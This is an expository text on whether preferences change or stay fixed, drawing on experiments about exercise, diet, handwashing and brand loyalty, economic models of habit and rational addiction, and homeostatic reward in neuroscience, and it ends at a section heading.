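Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2009) paid one group of American students $25 to visit the gym once, and another group a further $100 to go eight more times over the next four weeks. After the payments ended, the second group went about twice as often as before the experiment, while the group that had made a single visit changed little. Nearly all of the increase came from students who had not been regular gym-goers. Chapman and Gneezy point out that a person can discover a liking she already had by trying something once, which makes the single-visit group a useful comparison. One visit should have been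 enough for students who only needed to discover that they enjoyed exercise. It might not be enough for someone who starts to enjoy exercise only once she is fit, just as people often don't enjoy skiing until they can ski.

Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) ran a similar experiment at another university and found a much smaller lasting effect. In the weeks after payment stopped, the students who had been offered money made roughly one more gym visit a month than the others. They do not seem to have foreseen this increase. After the winter holiday, most of the difference had gone.

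Studies of other groups are no more encouraging. Heather Royer and colleagues (2015) paid workers at a large American company to use its gym for four weeks, and found only small effects after the payments stopped. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) offered new members of a gym $30 or $60 for nine visits in their first six weeks. The offer barely raised attendance while it lasted and had no effect afterwards, so most of these members made no extra visits that could have formed a habit.

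A few weeks away from the gym seem to undo much of the effect of paying students to go. This is easier to explain if the payments built a routine than if they gave students a taste for exercise, since a holiday disrupts a weekly routine but shouldn't make exercise less pleasant. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a new taste for exercise might also fade during a break, and fitness certainly does.

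The effects on children's eating lasted better. George Loewenstein, Joseph Price and Kevin Volpp (2016) offered about 8,000 children at 40 American elementary schools a small reward each time they ate a serving of fruit or vegetables at lunch, for three or five weeks. The share of children who ate a serving started at 39 per cent and about doubled during the scheme. Two months after it ended, the share was 21 per cent above its starting level in the three-week schools, at about 47 per cent of children, and 44 per cent above it in the five-week schools, at about 56 per cent.

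More weeks of practice therefore had a larger lasting effect, as we would expect if the children were slowly getting used to the taste. The repeated-tasting studies described earlier make that plausible. But whole schools took part, and a child may keep eating carrots because the other children at the table still do. Records of what children ate can't separate these explanations. They also can't rule out that some children ate vegetables they liked no better than before, much as some people in the coffee trial drank more unsweetened coffee without coming to like it.

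Handwashing is a useful comparison because few people do it for pleasure. In *Rational Habit Formation*, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) gave households in India soap dispensers with hidden timers that recorded each use. The households were rural, and the study took place in winter, when respiratory infections peak (American Economic Association, *Making healthy practices habitual*, 2022). The researchers monitored some households' handwashing and offered others rewards for it. Monitoring and rewards both increased handwashing, and the effects persisted well after they had ended.

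A lasting change in routine or in the effort washing took seems the likeliest reason that the monitored households went on washing more than households with only a dispenser. Seeing their children thrive might also have encouraged parents to continue, but children gained weight and height in every group that had a dispenser, so this can't easily explain the difference. Given Chapman and Gneezy's button, most of these families would presumably choose clean hands without the washing.

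Households that knew monitoring would start later also washed more before it started. Habit in the psychologist's sense, behaviour triggered by a cue such as the smell of dinner, doesn't explain this. The early washing makes sense if people expect practice to make washing easier once monitoring starts, which is how economists understand habit.

None of these experiments shows that payment can create a taste. Chapman and Gneezy also ask whether money alone can change people's tastes or whether people have to want the change. Nobody has tested this. A runner who hopes to learn to love running may respond differently to fifty paid runs than one who runs only for the money.

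### Brands that people take with them

Experiments on incentives last weeks or months, but tastes may form over decades. Researchers can study this slower process by looking at people who move, because they arrive with a long history of buying things in one place and then shop alongside neighbours with a different history.

Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined the shopping records of about 38,000 American households with information on where their members had lived. The leading brand of many everyday products varies from state to state. Suppose a woman moves from a state where one of two brands has 80 per cent of their combined sales to a state where it has 30 per cent. They estimate that about 60 per cent of that gap closes as soon as she moves, so she now buys the brand about half the time. The remaining 20 points close slowly, and more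 than ten of them are left after 20 years.

Migrants and their neighbours use the same shops, see the same prices and watch much the same advertising, so these can't explain why they buy different brands. Income is also an unlikely explanation, because being richer than their neighbours would not make migrants from different states favour different brands. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences formed in this way account for 40 per cent of the variation in market shares between places.

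Information is harder to rule out. A shopper who has always been content with one mayonnaise may never try the other, even in 20 years. What people know does affect the brands they choose. In later work on headache remedies, the same three economists and Jesse Shapiro found that pharmacists, who know that national brands and shops' own versions are chemically the same, bought the national brand only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper.

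A migrant might also buy the familiar jar out of habit in the psychologist's sense, reaching for it without looking at the others. Her shopping records would look the same whether she prefers the taste or just recognises the label. A blind tasting of both brands would show whether she prefers the taste.

### The cost of familiar food

*The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2016) studies people for whom familiar food was expensive. It uses Indian government surveys from 1983 and 1987–88, which recorded how much 240,000 households ate of 169 foods. About two-thirds of the households got fewer calories than the official norm. If these households still paid extra for the food of their home region, they must have wanted it quite badly.

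The surveys covered about ten households in each village or city block, so Atkin could compare people who had moved from another state with neighbours who faced the same prices. To account for income, he compared households of similar size and make-up that spent similar amounts on food. Migrants might still differ from other people in ways the surveys missed, so he also compared wives who had crossed a state border when they married with wives who had moved to a new village within their own state. These two groups looked very similar.

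Migrants got 1.6 per cent fewer calories than their neighbours. The average gap is small partly because some migrants' favourite foods were cheap in their new home, and these migrants got at least as many calories as the locals. The gap was largest, at 7.2 per cent, when husband and wife were both migrants and the typical diet of their home state gave fewer calories per rupee at local prices. That is about 160 calories a day on the average intake of 2,224. Among undernourished households in the same position, the gap was 5.3 per cent.

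Atkin also tested whether the gap arose because migrants did not know about the cheaper local foods or lacked the recipes and equipment to cook them well. Either problem should fade with time, but he found no sign that the gap disappeared many years after a move. The gap was also larger when only the husband was a migrant than when only the wife was. Lack of knowledge or equipment would predict the opposite, since women usually do the shopping and cooking in these households. Atkin attributes the result to husbands having more say over what the family eats.

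This is better evidence of taste than the brand study offers, because a hungry family has good reason to think about what it buys. The taste may still depend partly on reasons. Atkin counts beliefs and social attitudes as part of a food culture, and a family may cook rice partly because it reminds them who they are. During the Bengal famine of 1943, the authorities sent wheat and millet to people who normally ate rice, and much of the wheat spoiled in the stores for lack of demand. People may have left it because they didn't know how to cook it, because they disliked it, or both.

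In a 2013 paper, Atkin proposed an explanation for regional tastes. People eat a lot of whatever grows well nearby because it is cheap, and their children grow up liking it. When the region opens to trade, it exports that crop and the local price rises, so people pay more for the food they have learned to prefer. A forecast that ignored how past diet shapes their tastes would overestimate how much trade benefits them.

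### Sugar rationing in Britain

The end of sugar rationing comes closer to an experiment on early diet. Britain rationed sugar from 1940 until September 1953, and average intake then soon rose from about 40 grams a day to about 80. A child born in 1951 therefore spent her first two years in a country with little sugar, while one born in 1955 did not.

In *The Sweet Life* (2022), Tadeja Gracner, Claire Boone and Paul Gertler compared people born before and after this change. Those exposed to more sugar in infancy were still eating more of it decades later. People did not choose when they were born, and as adults the two groups faced the same shops, prices and health advice. They differed in age by only a few years. A slow drift in tastes between generations would not produce a sudden difference between neighbouring birth years, so the design avoids much of the difficulty in separating the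 effects of age and birth year. Both groups also spent most of their childhood after rationing, so the difference is less likely to come from what they ate at school age.

The design is less able to separate taste from income. Gracner and colleagues found that people with a sugar-rich infancy were also less likely to continue their education, hold a skilled job or build up much wealth. Poorer people may eat more sugar because it is cheap, whatever they prefer. The study also measured how much sugar people ate, not how much they liked it, so it can't show whether they would choose a sweeter drink in the kind of taste test the Monell researchers use with children.

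A second study of British rationing points in the opposite direction. Sweets came off the ration in April 1949 and went back on a few months later. Gerard van den Berg, Stephanie von Hinke and Adele Wang (2023) found that people who were in the womb during this break ate less sugar in later life. Both results may be right, since a few months of sweets for a pregnant woman are different from years of sugar for a small child. But the trial of sweet paste in Ghana found no clear effect on later preferences, so taken together, the three studies leave it uncertain whether early sugar gives people a lasting sweet tooth.

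### How much does past spending matter?

Economists have also looked for habits in the total amount that people spend. In a common version of the model, a person gets her enjoyment from

$$c_t - \gamma c_{t-1}$$

where $c_t$ is what she consumes this year, $c_{t-1}$ is what she consumed last year, and $\gamma$ measures the strength of the habit. If $\gamma$ is 0, the past does not matter. If it is 0.6 and she consumed 100 last year, consuming 100 again feels like 40, because she has grown used to it. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, it feels like 90.

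A person with a strong habit avoids sudden changes in spending, so researchers can estimate $\gamma$ from how much of last year's growth in consumption carries over into this year. If consumption grew by 10 per cent last year, a $\gamma$ of 0.6 implies growth of about 6 per cent this year, other things being equal, and a $\gamma$ of 0.1 implies about 1 per cent.

Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, gathered 597 estimates of habit strength from 81 studies. The estimates averaged 0.4 overall, but 0.6 in studies of whole economies and 0.1 in studies of individual households. The difference was still about 0.5 after the researchers allowed for 30 features of the studies, such as how often the data were collected.

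Some of those features do affect the estimates. Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2015) found in *Habit Formation in Consumption*, an earlier version of the analysis, that estimates from monthly data were about 0.3 lower. A person who buys shoes in March doesn't buy them again in April, so over short periods low spending tends to follow high spending, which looks like the reverse of a habit. Estimates were also about 0.2 lower when researchers modelled people as comparing their consumption with their own past rather than with other people's. Surprisingly, it made little difference whether a study covered only food or a wider range of goods, so the focus on food in many household surveys does not explain their low estimates.

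Errors in household surveys probably explain part of the gap. If a family overstates its food spending by 10 per cent in one survey, its spending seems to jump and then fall back in the next survey, even though nothing has changed. Such errors make growth in one period look negatively related to growth in the next, which lowers the estimate of $\gamma$ unless the researcher corrects for them. In national totals, most of these errors cancel out.

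National totals can mislead in the other direction. Christopher Carroll and colleagues (2020) showed that total spending can move as if people had strong habits when nobody has any. For example, a quarter of households might notice good economic news in each three-month period. Each household raises its spending all at once when it notices, but total spending climbs gradually over a year or more, as it would if everyone were slowly adjusting to a higher standard of living. If this is what happens, the national figure of 0.6 partly measures how slowly news spreads, and the household figure is closer to the strength of habit in a person.

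The parameter $\gamma$ measures how people adjust to a level of spending, so we could learn little about their tastes for particular things from even a reliable value of it. A migrant family could be indifferent to what it spent last year and still buy rice where wheat is cheaper, because its members grew up eating rice.

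## Can one fixed utility function explain changing tastes if it includes the past?

The formula $c_t - \gamma c_{t-1}$ is the same every year, but the enjoyment from a given amount of spending depends on what the person spent the year before. Perhaps every change of taste can be explained this way, by a fixed utility function that takes a changing past into account. In models of sequential choice, state augmentation means adding facts about the agent's past or body to the state while leaving the reward function unchanged. If the state includes how many black coffees the coffee drinker has had lately, a single function can give black coffee a low score in the first January and a high score in the second.

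### Taste as a skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made the boldest case for fixed tastes. People usually take the title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker suggested that we don't argue over tastes for the same reason we don't argue over the Rocky Mountains: both will be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, if behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden ones.

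To find hidden prices, they separated what people buy from what they want it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of coffee and tea, which a consumer compares as drinks and a merchant as stock. In Stigler and Becker's model, a household combines the goods it buys with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", and its utility depends only on the commodities. Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that people tend to like good music more as they hear more of it, and had treated this as a change in the person's tastes. Stigler and Becker instead gave the listener an unchanging utility function $U(M, Z)$, where $M$ is her appreciation of music and $Z$ is everything else she consumes. In year $j$ she produces

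$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = f(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

where $t_j$ is the time she spends on music and $S_j$ is her skill at appreciating it. The skill grows with her past appreciation and with her education, $E_j$. They called a stock of this kind "consumption capital".

Suppose an hour of her time is worth £20. As a beginner she gets two units of appreciation from an hour of Mozart, so each unit costs her £10. Five years later she gets five units from an hour, at £4 each. Appreciation has become cheaper compared with everything else she could do, so she consumes more of it, as she might eat more strawberries when the price falls. In full, the price of a unit is

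$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{MP_j} - A_j$$

where $w$ is the value of an hour, $MP_j$ is the appreciation that one more hour produces, and $A_j$ is the value of the time she will save later because listening today builds her skill. $A_j$ shrinks towards zero as she runs out of years in which to use the skill, so the price may rise again in old age.

She won't necessarily spend more time on music. Suppose, ignoring $A_j$, that she wanted four units at £10 each, which took two hours. If she wants 15 units at £4, she now listens for three hours and seems to have developed a passion for music. If she wants only eight, she listens for about an hour and a half. Whether she looks addicted depends on how strongly her demand responds to the price.

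Heroin has the opposite effect in Stigler and Becker's account. Each dose leaves the user with less "euphoric capital", so he needs more heroin to produce the same euphoria, and euphoria becomes more expensive. He consumes less euphoria, but if his demand for it is insensitive to price, he uses more heroin. Stigler and Becker therefore argue that insensitivity to price causes the growth in use, whereas economists usually suppose that addiction causes the insensitivity.

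They also had an explanation for routine. If comparing suppliers costs $C$, an item costs $p$, and the best price a shopper has found becomes worse by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase, her cheapest policy is to compare again after about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

purchases. If comparing takes £2 worth of time, mayonnaise costs £4 a jar and $\delta$ is 1 per cent, she should buy ten jars from the same shop before looking around. Someone watching her would see a habit, though she is only saving effort.

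Treating taste as a skill works better for music than for salt. People who eat mild soup for months may learn to get more from a little salt, but those in Blais and colleagues' year-long trial also came to rate very salty soup lower. Learning to enjoy mild soup wouldn't make salty soup less enjoyable. To explain taste for salt, the stock of past consumption has to be able to make one food more enjoyable and another less.

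### The habit stock and rational addiction

Later models replace the skill with a habit stock, a number that sums up past consumption and gives most weight to the recent past. Utility is $u(c, h)$, where $c$ is present consumption and $h$ the stock, and the stock follows the rule

$$h_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)h_t + c_t$$

where $\delta$ is now the share of the stock that wears off in each period. If half wears off each week and a new smoker has ten cigarettes a week, her stock goes from 0 to 10, 15, 17.5 and on towards 20. If she stops there, it halves every week. The earlier spending formula is the special case in which all of last year's stock wears off, so that $h_t = c_{t-1}$.

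Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, used a model of this kind to argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the person follows a consistent plan and considers future consequences. In their model, a habit can make someone worse off and also keener to continue. Suppose someone who has never smoked scores an evening with a cigarette at 6 and one without at 5. After a year of smoking, she scores them at 3 and 0. Both evenings have become worse, which is a form of tolerance, but the gain from smoking has risen from 1 to 3.

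A person who plans ahead may still hold back, because each cigarette adds to a stock that will harm her later. Becker and Murphy therefore call a good addictive for someone only if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. They call this adjacent complementarity. Leaving out any effect on her earnings, the condition is

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,u_{ch} > -u_{hh}$$

where $\sigma$ is the rate at which she discounts the future, $u_{ch}$ is how much each unit of stock adds to the appeal of one more unit of consumption, and $-u_{hh}$ is how quickly the harm from an extra unit of stock grows as the stock builds up. Let $\delta$ be 0.2, $u_{ch}$ be 1 and $-u_{hh}$ be 0.6. With a discount rate of 0.05, the left side is 0.45, so she cuts back as her stock grows. With a rate of 0.25, it is 0.65, and she smokes more. Someone who ignores the future completely needs only a positive $u_{ch}$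 to become addicted.

When the complementarity is strong, there is a tipping point. A person's consumption gradually falls to zero below it and climbs to a high level above it. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little, and why a temporary event can have a lasting effect. For example, a soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may build up enough stock to continue at home. Most American soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam stopped after they returned, but many did not.

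Robert Pollak (1970) and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1971) had already written models in which past consumption shapes present demand. They described the tastes themselves as changing and, according to Becker and Murphy, assumed that consumers are myopic, acting on today's tastes without considering how their choices will affect tomorrow's. Past consumption enters the calculation whether tastes are described as changing or fixed, so the disagreement over whether they "really" change may be only about words, but the difference in foresight is more substantial.

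### A diner who gets used to less salt

The salt trial can be turned into a small worked example. Let $p$ now stand for a diner's preferred level of salt. She starts at 0.72 per cent and eats meals with 0.33 per cent, the preferred levels that Blais and colleagues measured at the start and at week 24. Each week she suffers a loss of $(0.33 - p)^2$, and $p$ closes 20 per cent of the gap. The 20 per cent is invented, although it fits the trial's finding that most of the change came in the first three months. For meals with any salt level $c$, the rule is

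$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.2(c_t - p_t)$$

| Weeks on mild food | Preferred level $p$ | Loss in the coming week | Loss if $p$ had stayed at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.152 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.152 |
| 13 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.152 |

Over 52 weeks her losses add up to about 0.42. A model that keeps $p$ at 0.72 gives about 7.9, nearly 19 times as much, because it calculates the loss from each mild dinner as if it were the first.

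A modeller can treat her tastes as changing and give her a new utility function each week, $u_t(c) = -(c - p_t)^2$, or make $p$ part of the state and keep one fixed function, $u(c, p) = -(c - p)^2$. If she thinks no further than her next meal, each dish gets the same score under both versions on the day she chooses, so they always predict the same choice and no record of her meals could distinguish them.

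The two models can predict different choices if she plans ahead. Suppose she decides each week between salty meals at 0.72 and mild ones at 0.33, and a week of mild meals brings a health benefit worth 0.05. If she considers only the coming week, she compares that benefit with a loss of 0.152 and always chooses salty food. If she plans a year ahead with $p$ as part of the state, the benefits total 2.6 and the losses 0.42, so she switches to mild meals. If she plans for the same year but judges every meal by today's function, the losses total 7.9 and she doesn't switch.

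The second planner could avoid her mistake and still have a changing utility function. If she expected a new function every week, scored each week's meals by that week's function and added up the results, the sum would be the same as with the fixed function, and she would switch. The choice depends on whether she foresees how her meals will alter her tastes, and whether she judges later meals by the tastes she will have then.

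This diner also has a tipping point. If the shop runs out of salt and she has to eat mild food for two weeks, $p$ falls to 0.58. Mild meals then score −0.012 for the coming week, including the health benefit, and salty ones score −0.020. She therefore carries on with mild food even if she never thinks ahead, and $p$ keeps falling to 0.33. The coffee drinker's change began in a similar way, when the office kitchen ran out of sugar.

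### Changing what a person notices

Not every fixed function needs a stock of past consumption. In Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, what stays fixed is a ranking of bundles of properties, and what changes is which properties a person takes into account. If $M$ is the set of properties that currently matter to her, she weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when

$$\{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \;\geq\; \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

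where $\geq$ stands for the fixed ranking. Dietrich and List use the example of cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. If only sweetness matters to her at the moment, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, healthy one. When health comes to matter as well, she reverses that preference, although she may have known all along which cake was healthy.

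They prove that such a fixed ranking exists if a person's preferences meet two conditions and the sets of properties that can matter to her overlap in a suitable way. First, she must be indifferent between options that do not differ in any property she is taking into account. Second, if a further property comes to matter to her, her preference between any two options that both lack it must stay the same.

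Dietrich and List doubt that every such reversal can in general be treated as a response to information, as some economists would prefer. Information accumulates, so it can't easily explain someone who switches back and forth between two preferences as her surroundings change. It also doesn't explain a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. He already knows what wine is like, and he fears a change in what will matter to him.

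The model suits someone who gives up meat, who may start to see a steak as part of an animal, and the coffee drinker, who may have begun to notice the flavour of the beans. It suits the salt diner less well, because saltiness matters to her both before and after the diet, but she likes a different amount of it. A modeller could use the property "as salty as I like it", but whether a soup has that property depends on $p$, so the model again depends on the past. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) point out in *Preference Change* that models of this kind also do not cover people who gain or lose a preference altogether, such as someone who had no ranking of two films until she had to choose.

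In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2008) takes the thesis to be that people maximise expected utility with fixed tastes that everyone shares, and that this gives a general framework for explaining behaviour. He compares three models. In the first, only a person's information changes. In the second, her prior beliefs can also change, and in the third, her fundamental desires can change too. The first model is enough to explain the woman whose dentist persuaded her that sugar was riskier than she thought. If she gave dental risks more weight without learning anything new, we would need the second. Neither of these models explains the salt diner, because she can believe exactly what she believed before and still like her soup milder. To explain her change, we need the third model or a fixed function that includes $p$.

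Describing a change of desire is different from explaining it. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) treats changing a preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, but people rarely get used to bland soup that way. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) describes Bradley's model as a model of how a person restores consistency after some of her preferences have changed, and criticises it as unrealistic and for neglecting an important mechanism of change. A model like this could help to work out what else should change once the diner likes milder soup, such as her choice of restaurant, whereas the rule for $p$ is meant to explain why she came to like it.

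### Can the past explain too much?

If a modeller may add anything to the state, a fixed utility function can fit any sequence of choices. For example, let the state be the date, and let $U(c, t)$ be 1 if $c$ is what the person chose on date $t$ and 0 otherwise. This function never changes, and it ranks every choice the person made as the best available, but it can't be used to predict what she will choose tomorrow.

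Gene Callahan made a related complaint about Stigler and Becker in Mises Daily in 2001. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would normally say that her tastes had changed. Callahan thought Stigler and Becker had ruled out such changes by definition, by calling them changes in consumption capital. Stigler and Becker admitted that they had partly translated unstable tastes into other variables, and wrote that their hypothesis "is trivial" in one sense, because it only tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. They thought the translation worthwhile because explanations would then have to obey the rules that govern prices and incomes. But nobody can measure a listener's music capital except through her response to music, and a capital that rises whenever she listens more explains very little.

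Models that assume fixed tastes can make different predictions. Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have little effect on how much addicts use, and mainly to make them poorer. Becker and Murphy, who also assumed stable preferences, concluded that the more addictive a good is, the more a permanent price rise tends to reduce its use in the long run, and that severe punishments would greatly reduce the demand for heroin. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about existing addicts and the other is about long-run demand, which includes people who never start. But they would lead a government to expect quite different effects from a tax, so the predictions depend mostly on assumptions other than fixed tastes.

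The salt rule is easier to test, because researchers can measure $p$ by watching people salt their soup. With the 20 per cent set in advance, the rule predicts that the change will be fast at first and then level off, and that people who return to salty food will regain their old preference at the same rate. The trial supports the levelling off, but it didn't test a return to salty food.

A similar rule for sweetness fails if $p$ stands for the preferred sweetness of food in general, because the diets in the Sweet Tooth Trial did not change what people liked. A modeller could keep the rule by giving each food its own $p$, which fits the earlier suggestion that people learn how strong a particular kind of food should taste. The sugar trial proposed there, with less sweet versions of people's usual food, would test this idea. Setting the rate of adaptation to zero for sugar would also fit the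 results, but would not explain why salt is different.

Another test is whether people plan ahead. Suppose a government announces in January that cigarettes will cost more from July. Smokers who understand how habits form should start cutting down before July, so that they have a smaller stock of past smoking when the price rises. Myopic smokers would wait until the price rose. Becker and Murphy regarded this as a major way to tell rational addiction from myopic habits. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi (2001) found that Americans began to smoke less after states passed a tax increase but before it took effect. The Indian households that washed their hands more before monitoring began also seem to have planned ahead. The students who were paid to visit the gym, however, did not foresee that they would keep going.

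Other evidence for rational addiction is weaker. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that smoking per head had fallen by 34 per cent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers, and argue that myopic smokers would not have responded to news of harm decades away. That suggests many people care about the future, but they could do so without understanding how smoking changes their tastes. The usual statistical test looks for links between consumption in neighbouring periods, but Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst (2004) found that it made milk, eggs and oranges appear addictive when they applied it to total sales.

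Even a perfect test of this kind would test only whether smokers look ahead. Smokers who expect smoking to change their tastes, and who care about the people they will become, would also cut down before July, so their behaviour can't show that a single function explains the tastes they expect to have.

### Which tastes are better to have?

With a fixed function, we seem able to say whether the diner is better off with her old tastes or her new ones. Under $u(c, p) = -(c - p)^2$, a salty meal when $p$ is 0.72 and a mild one when $p$ is 0.33 both score 0, so once she has adapted she is exactly as well off as before, apart from any benefit to her health. But the modeller put that equality into the function. Her utility could just as well be

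$$u(c, p) = -(c - p)^2 + g(p)$$

where $g(p)$ is any number that depends on her preferred level. When she sits down to eat, $p$ is already settled, so $g(p)$ adds the same amount to every dish and can't affect which one she picks. If $g$ is 1 for people who are used to mild food and 0 for people who are used to salty food, then adapting made her life better. If the numbers are the other way round, it made her life worse. The meals of a diner who never thinks ahead are consistent with both.

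We could learn more from a planner's choices, because she partly decides what to get used to. But her choices would be a good guide only if she predicted her later feelings correctly. Asking people how much they enjoy their food before and after they adapt might help, but a rating of 8 this year may not stand for the same pleasure as an 8 last year.

Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but say they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming. That conclusion depends on addicts following a consistent plan. Gruber and Köszegi proposed a model in which smokers keep meaning to quit and keep putting it off. It makes many of the same predictions about how much people smoke, but it justifies a much higher tax, because smokers may benefit from being pushed to quit. A government can't work out the right tax from choices that fit both models, and for the same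 reason, state augmentation alone can't settle what an assistant should do for someone whose tastes are changing.

### Age as part of the state

Growing up is the hardest change to explain by a person's past. The liking for intense sweetness fades in adolescence, but it should grow if children get better at enjoying sweets with practice, as they do with music. A modeller could instead assume a stock of past consumption that slowly puts a child off sugar, but then the children who had eaten the most should grow out of it first. However, the American children who had regularly drunk sweetened water as babies preferred more sugar than the others.

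In Stigler and Becker's model, age matters because of the skills people have built up and the years they have left. For example, older people change their habits less when their surroundings change because they have less time to benefit from learning new habits. A 15-year-old has almost as many years ahead of her as a ten-year-old, so the difference in years left can't explain why she wants less sugar in her drink.

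Becker and Murphy allow events to alter the stock directly. In the notation used here, the rule becomes

$$h_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)h_t + c_t + z_t$$

where $z_t$ stands for experiences such as adolescence, divorce or losing a job. Without this term, all teenagers who had never smoked would have the same stock of zero and, other things being equal, should be equally likely to start. A modeller could add a large negative $z_t$ at puberty to the stock for sweetness, or simply make age, $a$, part of the state and write $U(c, a)$. Either change would reproduce the decline. But any series of changing functions $u_{10}, u_{11}, u_{12}$ and so on can be written as one fixed function by setting $U(c, a) = u_a(c)$. Without some independent reason for how $U$ varies with $a$, calling the function fixed adds nothing.

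Researchers can also run a check with salt that they can't run with age. They could put the diner back on salty food until $p$ returned to 0.72 and see whether she chose as she did at first, but they can't make her ten again. They could compare her with other ten-year-olds if everyone shared one function, as Stigler and Becker proposed. But children of the same age differ widely in how much sweetness they prefer, so the shared function would have to include many more facts about each child.

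A bodily state that researchers can measure or alter is more useful, as testosterone was in the hamster experiment. Bone growth might play a similar part in children's liking for sweetness. If it does, children who finish growing late should keep their sweet tooth longer than other children.

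## Is there a fixed reward function in the brain beneath changing tastes?

Some neuroscientists propose that biology gives every animal a fixed rule for what is rewarding, based mainly on what its body needs. On this view, tastes change because needs rise and fall, and because the animal learns what satisfies them. If this view is right, a fixed reward function is part of the brain as well as a modeller's way of describing choices, and experiments could show what it contains.

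### Primary reward and learned value

A primary reward is something an animal finds rewarding without first learning that it leads to anything else, such as water when the animal is thirsty. A learned value is an estimate, built up from experience, of how much reward an option will bring. Money has only learned value, because nobody is born wanting banknotes. In reinforcement learning, an agent often updates its estimate $Q$ after each experience by a rule that in its simplest form is

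$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns.

Suppose black coffee always gives the coffee drinker a reward of 4, because the caffeine outweighs the bitterness, but she starts by expecting 0. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, her estimate rises to 2, 3 and then 3.5 over three cups. If tea is worth 3.2 to her, she chooses tea at first and coffee by the end, though the reward from coffee never changed. However, this doesn't explain why her colleague's sweet coffee tasted unpleasant, because a fixed $r$ would make it as rewarding as it was a year earlier.

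The word "reward" also covers two things that can change separately. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, separated "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or a cue for it. They also call this pull incentive salience, and it need not be a conscious wish. They argued that the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but not liking, based on earlier research and their own study of rats with severely depleted dopamine. The smell of coffee might make someone want a cup more without making her enjoy it more.

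Berridge and Aldridge treat wanting as a form of decision utility, the value shown by a person's choices, as opposed to experienced utility, the pleasure she gets. Her brain could therefore follow a fixed rule for pleasure while her choices changed, or the reverse. Anyone looking for a single reward function has to say whether it is meant to describe choices or pleasure.

### Reward as a return to balance

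Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical version of the proposal. The body keeps variables such as temperature and blood glucose near certain levels, called set points. Let $h_i$ now stand for the present level of variable $i$, and $h_i^*$ for its set point. The animal's "drive" measures how far its whole body is from where it should be:

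$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

where $H$ is the list of all the levels, and $m$ and $n$ set how steeply drive rises with distance. If something the animal eats or does changes the levels by $K$, its reward is the fall in drive:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

If energy is the only variable, with a set point of 10, and $m$ is 2 and $n$ is 4, drive is the square of the distance from 10. A bowl of pasta that adds 4 takes a hungry woman from 4 to 8, so her drive falls from 36 to 4 and she gets a reward of 32. If she is nearly full, at 9, the same bowl takes her to 13. Her drive rises from 1 to 9, so the same formula makes the pasta punishing, with a reward of −8.

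The pasta's value also depends on other needs. If the hungry woman is also very thirsty, at 4 on a similar scale for water, the pasta is worth only about 15 to her. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to animal experiments in which one need weakens the appeal of things that satisfy another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

Starving herself to enjoy dinner more doesn't increase her total reward under this formula. Going from 10 down to 4 gives a reward of −36, and eating her way back gives +36. If she values a reward one step later at 90 per cent of its present value, she loses 3.6 overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, for an animal that discounts the future and ends up at its set points, the plan that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps its body closest to balance, with earlier deviations counting for more.

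One difficulty is that food is rewarding as soon as someone tastes it, long before it has much effect on the body. In an experiment published in 1969, David McFarland trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water. He then disconnected that key and gave them a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some birds and straight to the stomach for others. Only the birds that received water in the mouth took to the yellow key, but both groups needed the same total amount of water to be satisfied. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate what a food will do for the body, and bases the reward on that estimate.

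This would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. The estimate might be learned or evolved. If it were entirely learned, people who had drunk diet cola for years should have stopped finding it rewarding.

To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, $T$, for delicious food, which the eater gets whether or not she needs the food. If a sauce adds a bonus of 10 to the nearly full woman's second bowl, the bowl's reward rises from −8 to 2 and she eats it. They also show that adding the bonus is equivalent to raising her set point by $T/2K$, which here is 1.25. With a set point of 11.25 and no bonus, the reward is again 2. It would also be 2 if her set point were still 10 and her brain underestimated her energy level by 1.25. Someone who only saw her take second helpings couldn't tell whether pasta had become more delicious, her set point had moved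 or her sense of fullness was wrong.

### Pleasure and the state of the body

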